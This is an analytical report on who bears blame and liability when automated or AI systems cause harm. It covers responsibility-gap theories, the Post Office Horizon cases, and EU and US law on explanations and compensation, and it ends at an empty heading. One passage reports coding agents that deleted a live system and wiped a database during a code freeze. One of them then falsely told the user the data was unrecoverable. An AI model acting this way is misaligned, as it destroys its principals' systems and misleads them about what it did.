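A complete record can show that a supplier sent a file, a model produced a score and an officer signed a refusal, but not whether any of them did wrong. In some of these cases, nobody may deserve blame. In others, several people deserve some, but investigators can't easily divide it, or the wrong person gets blamed.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

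In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame. The argument has three premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The people who make and use a learning system cannot predict or control a particular output.
3. The system itself cannot take the blame.

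If all three are true, nobody is responsible for that output. Matthias argues for the first two and largely takes the third for granted.

With an ordinary machine, the maker hands control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, because everybody knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for behaviour that a machine has yet to learn. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. When it wrongly tells a healthy person that they have cancer, the designers have still made the right trade-off, and there is no senior pathologist in the area to check the result.

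Much of the documented large-scale harm falls outside this argument. Matthias accepts that errors in a conventional program are always human errors, since somebody wrote every line and anyone can inspect it. This applies to Robodebt's averaging and Bank of America's fraud filter. A responsibility gap could arise only with predictive models and language-model agents.

### Objections to the three premises

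Lauwaert and Oimann argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that people can be to blame for harm even if they had no control when it happened. One example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but knew the risk and decided to drive, which Lauwaert and Oimann consider enough for responsibility. Similarly, an army officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. Somebody also controls the decision to deploy an unpredictable system.

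They dispute the second premise, arguing that people can foresee the kinds of mistake a system will make, even if not each one. The owner of a self-driving car does not know when it might hit a cyclist, but knows, or should have found out, that it could.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He writes that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. That may be right about a single output, but a deployer decides about thousands of cases at once, and an error rate is the information it needs for that decision. HMRC could not know which eligible parents its rollout would affect, but its pilot had given it good reason to expect that there would be thousands.

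In the Lokken case, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing (Killoran and Park, 2026, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*). UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. If the 90% figure comes from successful appeals, it has the same weakness as other overturn rates, which cover only decisions that were appealed. If the plaintiffs proved the allegation, the company could hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody can predict a model's individual outputs.

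On the third premise, Lauwaert and Oimann agree that today's systems cannot take the blame, because blame makes sense only if it can affect the one who receives it. They are less sure about future systems. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to insist that a machine could never feel pain. But the ability to feel pain would not be enough for responsibility, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase.

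Killoran and Park also think that AI cannot be responsible, but they want investigators to listen when people blame it. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the deployer or developer has explained too little. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that staff have lost authority they should have. This is a reasonable way to start an investigation, though they have not tested whether it identifies the people responsible.

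The objections leave one kind of case unresolved. The driver with epilepsy could have taken a bus, but the rural clinic may have no other way to diagnose cancer. If the system is the best option available and the clinic warns patients about false alarms, it is hard to see what anyone did wrong. A surgeon is in a similar position when a patient dies in a worthwhile operation with a known 1% risk of death. Lauwaert and Oimann would still call the clinic responsible, because they take responsibility to mean being a candidate for blame, whether or not blame follows. They also accept that a gap can exist if nobody could have foreseen the harm. In practice, much depends on whether the decision to deploy was reasonable, given the error rate, the alternatives and the cost of better safeguards.

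### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the result, and each can claim that their part was too small to matter. This differs from Matthias's gap, in which no one is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design had several flaws. Many people were at fault, and it was difficult to divide the blame among them.

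Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks investigators give up on individuals too early. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because each replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse executives who could not have foreseen a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

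He also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. It would be difficult to find anyone at HMRC who caused all the wrongful suspensions, but particular people decided to postpone the payroll check.

Thompson concedes that the total harm can still exceed the sum of everybody's faults. He proposes appointing people in advance to look for flaws in how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they do nothing. These people need to know the organisation well and be independent of it, which is a difficult combination. HMRC's new director-led group presumably knows HMRC well, but it is not independent.

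### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

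Elish does not expect operators to be blamed in every case. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians who operated it largely escaped blame, because they could not have seen that anything was wrong and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

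The benefits scandals came to light slowly, and the inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands criticised ministers and institutions rather than clerks. This fits Elish's expectation that operators take the blame mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident. An employee would be more likely to be blamed if an agent emptied a bank account minutes after the employee approved the payment.

### Accountability sinks

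In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that produces decisions nobody seems responsible for. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel guest whose room is not ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but cannot reach the executive who cut the cleaning staff. Davies's "fundamental law of accountability" is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. A sink therefore works by keeping affected people's complaints from changing anything. Bank of America's freezes worked much like this, because customers had to go through a state department they could rarely reach.

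Taken literally, this law would let an organisation escape accountability by giving up its power to change decisions. It is more convincing if it also covers the earlier choice to set up the arrangement, which somebody could have made differently.

In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies explains that he set out to write a book about how bad managers were but came to think that some accountability sinks are necessary. A judge, for example, should follow the written law rather than personal preference. Davies argues for repairing, above all, the channel through which people can reach those who make decisions about them. On that view, an office may apply a rule without exceptions as long as complaints can lead it to change the rule.

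The four ideas lead to different expectations about who takes the blame, and an investigator can check which of them fits a case.

| Idea | Who is likely to take the blame | What would show that it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, and nobody deserves it | Someone deployed the system despite knowing of a safer, affordable option |
| Many hands | Nobody, or the organisation as a whole, though several people deserve some | One person's decision made most of the difference |
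| Moral crumple zone | The nearest operator | The operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm |
| Accountability sink | Nobody whom the person affected can reach | A complaint reaches someone who can change the decision |

### The accountability vacuum

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that AI agents now act faster than institutions can assign responsibility or repair the harm. It identifies three causes. Causation is distributed, so no single person controls every step. Agents can finish before a human can intervene. Legal and ethical norms, which people developed for human decisions made one after another, have gaps.

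One of their cases is the Amazon outage involving the coding agent Kiro. They write that the agent, assigned to fix a defect, deleted a live system and rebuilt it. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but the rule had been written for human engineers and did not cover the agent. In another case from 2025, a coding agent from Replit wiped a database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live program. It then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he later restored it by hand.

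Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented the Amazon outage, and that the company unfairly blamed an engineer whose permissions were too broad. They may be right about the blame, but their own account suggests that Amazon could have prevented the outage by extending the approval rule to agents. A deployer can set limits beforehand even when an agent acts too fast for anyone to step in partway.

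Little in the three elements is new. Distributed causation is the problem of many hands, and Matthias wrote in 2004 that some machines work too fast for people to supervise. Norms were not missing in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada, which he won under old rules on careless statements. Medsker and Virmani reply that Moffatt had a clear loss, a single cause and a competent tribunal, and that these conditions rarely occur together, but give no figures.

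Their more original point concerns the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company that attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour" can therefore make the agent seem responsible, even though people chose its permissions and deployed it.

Better Markets' *When the machine decides liability* argues that the data provider, developer and deployer can all be accountable, rather than no one, and that the question is how to divide accountability among them. It describes a harder problem, in which many firms use agents trained on the same few models and all of them move faster than regulators can respond. This would be a new difficulty, because each firm might have behaved sensibly on its own.

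### Answering, taking the blame and paying

People can owe three different things after a harmful decision, and each has its own conditions. But Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so it seems to follow that if nobody deserves blame, nobody is liable.

- Answering for a decision means explaining it and correcting it if it was wrong. This takes access to the record and authority over the outcome, but no fault.
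- Blame requires fault, so the person must have been able to know better and act differently.
- Payment can follow from fault, but it can also fall on whoever profits from an activity or can best spread the cost.

Matthias describes how losses can be covered without anyone being blamed. In Matthias's example, a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars because of poor visibility. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Australia is compensating Robodebt's victims even though no court will rule on whether particular officials acted unlawfully.

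Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes a common argument that organisations should be held responsible because they have the greatest capacity to compensate people and carry out reforms. But he warns against holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" may also suffer few consequences and cut short the search for the people at fault.

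### A refusal in which everyone followed the procedure

Suppose Ruth, who is 70, needs an operation to relieve pressure on a spinal nerve. Her insurer covers it for patients who have tried six weeks of physiotherapy. Ruth has done so, but paid for it herself.

1. A data supplier sends the insurer Ruth's treatment history, compiled from insurance claims. Its documentation states that the history leaves out treatment that patients paid for themselves.
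2. A developer's model flags her request because the history shows no physiotherapy. The manual explains that the model counts missing treatment as treatment not given. As the developer promised, 95% of the model's flags are right.
3. The insurer has tested the model, has a doctor review every flagged request and allows appeals.
4. The doctor has four minutes. She reads the summary, as the procedure requires, and refuses the request. The physiotherapist's letter is on page 40 of the attached notes.

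Ruth wins her appeal nine weeks later, but by then the nerve damage is permanent.

Nobody could have predicted that the model would be wrong about Ruth. But if it flags 2,000 requests a year, about 100 of them wrongly, and the doctors catch 40 of those mistakes, the insurer can expect 60 wrongful refusals. Reading the full notes would take an extra 15 minutes per request, or 500 hours a year. At $120 an hour, that costs $60,000, or $1,000 per wrongful refusal if the extra reading prevented all 60. An insurer that knew this and still allowed only four minutes per request made a bad choice, and the managers who set the limit deserve blame even though everyone followed the procedure.

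If the notes seldom contained the letters and a full reading caught only two of the 60 mistakes, each mistake prevented would cost $30,000. The managers would then have a better defence, unless they had overlooked a cheaper check, such as asking patients whether they had paid for physiotherapy themselves.

This is also a case of many hands. The supplier's documentation and the developer's manual were accurate, but only someone who read both would realise that the model would misjudge patients who had paid for their own treatment. The insurer was the only party sure to have both. An investigator following Thompson would ask whose job it was to compare them and, if it was nobody's, who should have assigned it.

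If a newspaper reported the story, the reviewing doctor would be the person most likely to be blamed, because her name is on the refusal. She could have turned to page 40, but she didn't have time to read every patient's full notes.

Whether the insurer has created an accountability sink depends on what it does after the appeal. Ruth reached someone who could change the decision in her case, but if the insurer corrects only her file, her complaint won't help the next patient who paid for physiotherapy.

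The vacuum argument fits Ruth's case less well. Several parties contributed to the refusal, but speed was not the problem, because the refusal stood for nine weeks. A clear rule also entitled her to the operation.

Morally, whatever a court might decide, the obligations could be divided like this:

| Party | What it should explain | Blame | Payment to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | What its histories leave out | None, since it disclosed the omission | None |
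| Developer | Why the model counts missing treatment as not given | Little, if its warning was clear | Perhaps a share, if it profits from each refusal |
| Reviewing doctor | What she read before refusing | Little, given four minutes | None |
| Insurer | The whole refusal, and what it has changed since | Most, if $1,000 would have prevented the mistake | Most or all |

The insurer should pay even if preventing the mistake would have cost $30,000 and nobody was to blame. It chose the process and can spread the cost over all its members, and Ruth could do neither. Having to compensate all 60 patients would also give the insurer a reason to look for a cheaper check, and nobody would have to prove fault.

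## How the law assigns liability when the decision cannot be reconstructed

Morally, Ruth's insurer should pay her whether or not anyone was at fault. But to win an ordinary negligence claim, she would have to show that a particular party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure more likely than not caused her nerve damage. If nobody kept a record of how the refusal came about, that counts against her, even though she never had control over the record. Legislators and courts have several ways of dealing with this problem, which differ in how much the claimant must still prove.

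### California's ban on blaming the AI

One approach is to hold the deployer responsible for what its system does, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. California adopted part of this approach in a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

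AB 316 does not make anybody liable. It adds to California's general rule, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant in negligence must still prove that

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant fell short of it;
- this caused the harm;
- the loss is of a kind that negligence law compensates, which often excludes purely financial loss.

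In California, a company can't defend itself by telling a jury that its AI agent acted alone. It may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did may have much the same effect as the banned defense. *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

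AB 316 is most useful to a claimant who challenges the decision to deploy the system. Ruth could argue that four minutes was too little time for a doctor to check a flag, and she would not need to know why the model flagged her. The law gives little help to a claimant who has to show what went wrong in a particular run. If several companies are at fault, California generally lets the claimant collect the whole financial loss from any one of them, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Dividing those damages also requires evidence of who did what.

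### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office cases are the best-known warning about who has to prove that a computer was wrong. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon did not use a learned model. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and regularly had to confirm that the cash in the branch matched Horizon's figure. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they cover almost any shortfall.

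Some shortfalls existed only in the software. The Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village, froze the screen while someone was recording a cash transfer, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. In 2015 the software recorded one £8,000 transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. Castleton could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost and had to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data from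 Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, whose conclusions Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes as incorrect. Since then the courts of England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The Post Office could rely on this presumption when subpostmasters were tried. A subpostmaster could in theory have rebutted it with Fujitsu's error logs, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had the logs, and a defendant had to know roughly what was in them to ask for the right ones.

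The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence from 1999 to 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The annual average rose from about eight to more than fifty. The Post Office could have seen from its own figures, without understanding any of the code, that either subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or something was wrong with the new system.

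A civil case brought by 555 former subpostmasters exposed the truth. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that early versions of Horizon were far from robust, that bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. According to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

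### Whether to drop the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the rule. It suggested the law might distinguish ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence generated by a program. In its announcement, the UK government attributed the Post Office cases to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court.

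The Post Office's failure to disclose its evidence of bugs was part of the problem, but the presumption that computers work correctly made that failure easier. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, withholding the error logs would have left a gap in its case. *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), by PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study probabilistic systems in criminal justice, recommends moving the burden of proof to prosecutors and software developers. Requiring such proof for every text message would waste a lot of court time, which was a main reason for repealing the old rule, so the ministry's distinction seems sensible.

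The government that issued the call for evidence left office in 2026. The official page still lists the call as closed, apparently without a published outcome.

A presumption of this kind fits learned models even less well. Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed a shortfall that did not exist, but a fraud model with a precision of 9% is working as its developer intended when it flags an honest customer. Proof that the model was operating correctly is therefore almost no evidence of whether that customer committed fraud. People can also face a harmful burden of proof without a formal presumption, as when Robodebt and MiDAS sent them demands and left them to disprove the debts.

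### Disclosure, inferences and strict liability

A disclosure order, such as the one against UnitedHealth in the Lokken case, can only make a party hand over records that exist. If nobody kept a log, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

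Modern American rules are less generous to claimants. In the federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can anticipate a lawsuit. If it loses them, the court may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable, but only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A deployer that never stored its agent's tool calls, or that routinely deletes them after 30 days, will usually escape this presumption. The presumption would protect people much better if the law also required deployers to keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but only from December 2027.

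Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself. In 1863 a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a passer-by, who could not say why it fell. The court allowed the claim because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. The same inference could help when an automated decision cannot be explained, especially if the event should never happen, such as an agent paying the same invoice 400 times. It works badly for a system with a known error rate. If a carefully tested model wrongly flags one customer in a hundred, a wrong flag is no sign that anyone was careless.

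Strict liability removes the need to prove fault at all.

| Technique | What the claimant must still show | If nobody kept a record |
|---|---|---|
| Barring the autonomy defence | Carelessness and causation | Little help, unless the decision to deploy was itself careless |
| Disclosure order | That the records are relevant | No help |
| Adverse inference | That the other side should have kept the record and, in US federal courts, usually bad intent | Helps only if there was a duty to keep it |
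| Inferring carelessness from the accident | That such things rarely happen without carelessness | Works for freak events, poorly for expected errors |
| Strict liability | Harm, and its link to a defect or wrongful decision | Works best, though the link can still be hard to prove |

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive combines several of these techniques. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software, as the National Law Review notes. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

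Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses, and a patient falls into a coma after an overdose. The hospital's log contains the doses but no reasons. The patient could proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents facts that make the claim plausible, and the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the system was defective.
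3. If the manufacturer does disclose it but the system is too complex for the patient to prove the case without excessive difficulty, the patient can show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused the harm. The court then presumes whichever element the patient could not prove.
4. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that a nurse had entered the wrong weight.

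Of the rules discussed here, this one works best when the cause is unknown, because the patient does not have to prove carelessness or show why the system chose that dose.

The directive covers few of the harms in earlier sections, however. It compensates for injury, including psychological harm, and for damage to property and data. Material damage has no minimum value, according to Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a stopped benefit or a payment to the wrong person. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only in certain cases, such as when it substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed companion directive that was meant to ease the burden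 of proof in fault-based claims and could have helped more people with financial losses.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

Several laws give people a right to know why a decision went against them, rather than a right to compensation. A decision that even the deployer can't explain is a useful test of this right. Suppose a lender's language-model agent reads an applicant's bank statements and credit history and refuses a €10,000 loan. The lender keeps the application and the refusal letter but none of the agent's intermediate steps. When an employee runs the same application again, the agent approves it.

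The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The applicant can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

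In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which is that an organisation can have an employee approve each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan, and it argued in effect that the bank had made the decision. The referring court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

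The judges were trying to prevent people from being left without an explanation. If the law treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. HMRC's staff relied on the Home Office's matches in a similar way. British courts may take the ruling into account but, since Brexit, do not have to follow it.

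### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given her no meaningful information about the logic, or at least had not adequately said why it couldn't. The CJEU then clarified what such an explanation must contain, in a ruling summarised in its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025):

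- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

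The company must also explain any difference between the score it calculated and the one it told her about, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Scholars had long argued over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation or only a weaker right to general information because, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The ruling largely settles the argument in favour of a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

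In the loan example, the lender can list the data the agent received but cannot explain how the agent used them. Telling the applicant how different data would have changed the result would not help, because identical data produced both a refusal and an approval. The outcome depended partly on chance, and the lender would struggle to describe that as a principle it had applied. It would therefore probably be in breach.

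The missing explanation does not entitle the applicant to compensation for losing the loan, because the GDPR compensates only damage caused by a breach, and this loss was caused by the refusal. The right to have a person reconsider the application is more useful here, since an employee can make a new decision without knowing what the agent did.

People elsewhere may be entitled to less information. India's data protection act gives people the right to a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

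### Article 86 and its uncertain start date

Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main points of the decision. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or that set prices for health and life insurance.

Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right applies even when the decision is not fully automated. The preamble refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output" of a system, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows, so the right still applies when a human signs off on the decision. But systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the high-risk credit category, and the act generally does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. The right would therefore probably not have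 covered Bank of America's fraud filter or Robodebt's averaging.

It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted that summer, did not change this date. However, the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules classifying these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the right has been in force since August but depends on a category that does not yet apply, so a deployer could reasonably argue that it owes no explanations until December 2027.

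The act covers high-risk systems that were already in use before the postponed date only if someone later changes their design significantly, so a bank that leaves an old credit model unchanged may never have to comply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

In the loan example, the lender could probably satisfy Article 86 by explaining that an agent assessed the application, that no employee reviewed it and that the stated reason was insufficient income. The lender could truthfully say all this without knowing why the agent reached that result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines linking explanations to redress and argues that the GDPR's understanding of an explanation should also apply to Article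 86. If courts accepted that argument, the lender would have to say much more.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using an algorithm too complex to explain did not excuse them from these requirements.

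This explanation duty is the hardest to meet when the cause is unknown. A lender that cannot identify the real reasons for a refusal cannot write a lawful notice, so the rule in effect forbids lenders from refusing loans with a system whose decisions cannot be reconstructed. The loan agent would fail this test unless an employee made a new decision for their own reasons.

Even when a model is fully understood, a refusal may have no single main reason. Suppose a model refuses anyone who both earns less than $30,000 and has held a bank account for less than two years. An applicant who earns $28,000 and opened an account last year could have qualified by fixing either problem. "Insufficient income" and "account too new" are both true reasons, and a lender that gives only one doesn't tell the applicant about the other way to qualify. When hundreds of factors interact, different methods of ranking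 the reasons can produce different notices for the same refusal.

| Duty | What the lender owes the loan applicant | If nobody knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | The procedure and principles actually applied | Probably a breach, but the applicant can demand human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The lender can probably comply |
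| US credit law | The specific reasons for the refusal | The lender cannot comply, so it should not use the system |

Where the law requires a public body to give reasons for a decision, a court can also set the decision aside because the reasons are inadequate and order the body to decide again. The claimant does not have to discover what went wrong. But a new decision cannot undo the harm suffered in the meantime, and few people who have lost a benefit can afford to go to court.

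### State laws that require a doctor to decide

Several American states have tried to keep software from refusing medical care by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, provides that an AI or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary, "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

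The statute's weak point is the phrase "reviewing and considering". The statute does not specify how long a review must take or what evidence of it the insurer must keep. Software may still select which requests reach the reviewer, summarise the file and recommend a refusal. In Ruth's case, a doctor read a summary and made the decision, so the insurer could argue that it had complied. A patient could reply that a doctor who never opened the notes had not considered the patient's clinical history. That is the better reading of the statute, but the patient would need a record of what the doctor opened.

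Other states chose different wording. Nebraska forbids an insurer to use an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for a refusal, so almost any human involvement may satisfy the rule. Texas goes further and bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026 Arizona has required medical directors to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule describes a proper review well, but a doctor's signature doesn't show whether the doctor thought carefully before agreeing with the software.

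These laws work without reconstructing the decision when no qualified person was involved, because the missing name is enough to prove a violation, but they work poorly when someone signed. They also don't protect many patients, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most American workers insured through a job. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so Gene Lokken's family could not have relied on such a law.

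### Contracts between vendors and deployers

When a deployer has to compensate someone, its contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover the money. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a health insurer pays a vendor $300,000 a year, and a faulty update leads to 400 wrongful refusals that cost $2,000 each to put right. The insurer can recover at most $300,000 of the $800,000 total. The vendor then has too little reason to test its updates, although it is best able to do so.

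Vendors also often require the customer to have a person review the output. This can be good practice, but after a failure the vendor can say that the customer did not review it properly. If nobody can establish whether the model or the reviewer made the decisive mistake, the contract in effect decides which company bears the loss. The contract does not bind patients, who can still sue either company if the law gives them a claim.

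### Insurance exclusions

Companies normally insure themselves against claims like these, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim connected with a company's use of AI.

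Verisk's clauses may matter less for the harms described here than their publicity suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and even before the clauses they usually did not pay for wrongful refusals of benefits or mistaken payments. The clauses also target systems that generate content, so they would not obviously apply to a fixed rule or a fraud score. Berkley's exclusion is more serious because it applies to professional liability policies, which do cover financial losses.

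An unknown cause can help the policyholder, because American courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. If a company cannot tell whether an employee or an AI agent sent a payment to the wrong account, its insurer may not be able to either. A broadly worded exclusion reduces this advantage, since it is easier to show that a loss was connected with AI than that AI caused it.

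Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI failures. They will want to see test results and logs before they set a price, which could improve record-keeping more than some of the laws above. If no insurer will cover a use at a price the deployer can afford, that is a warning sign, although insurers may simply have too little data.

### Compensation without finding the cause

A compensation scheme can avoid the question of cause almost entirely. Under the Post Office schemes, many subpostmasters can accept a fixed £75,000 without a detailed assessment, and those whose convictions have been quashed can accept £600,000. Those who lost more can ask for an individual assessment instead. Nobody has to identify which bug caused which shortfall, which would often be impossible 20 years later. But taxpayers fund the schemes, which had paid out more than £1 billion by the summer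 of 2025. Fujitsu accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but that does not legally require it to pay.

Governments set up the Horizon and Robodebt compensation schemes after years of harm. The United States, by contrast, has a standing scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. If an injury listed in the scheme's table appears within the time limit for that injury, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A benefits office could adopt a similar table. For example, it might have to compensate anyone evicted within three months of a wrongful suspension of benefits, unless it could prove that the suspension did not cause the eviction. Some people would receive money for evictions that would have happened anyway, but very few families received compensation from HMRC, which required proof of loss or distress.

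### Whether strict rules deter useful automation

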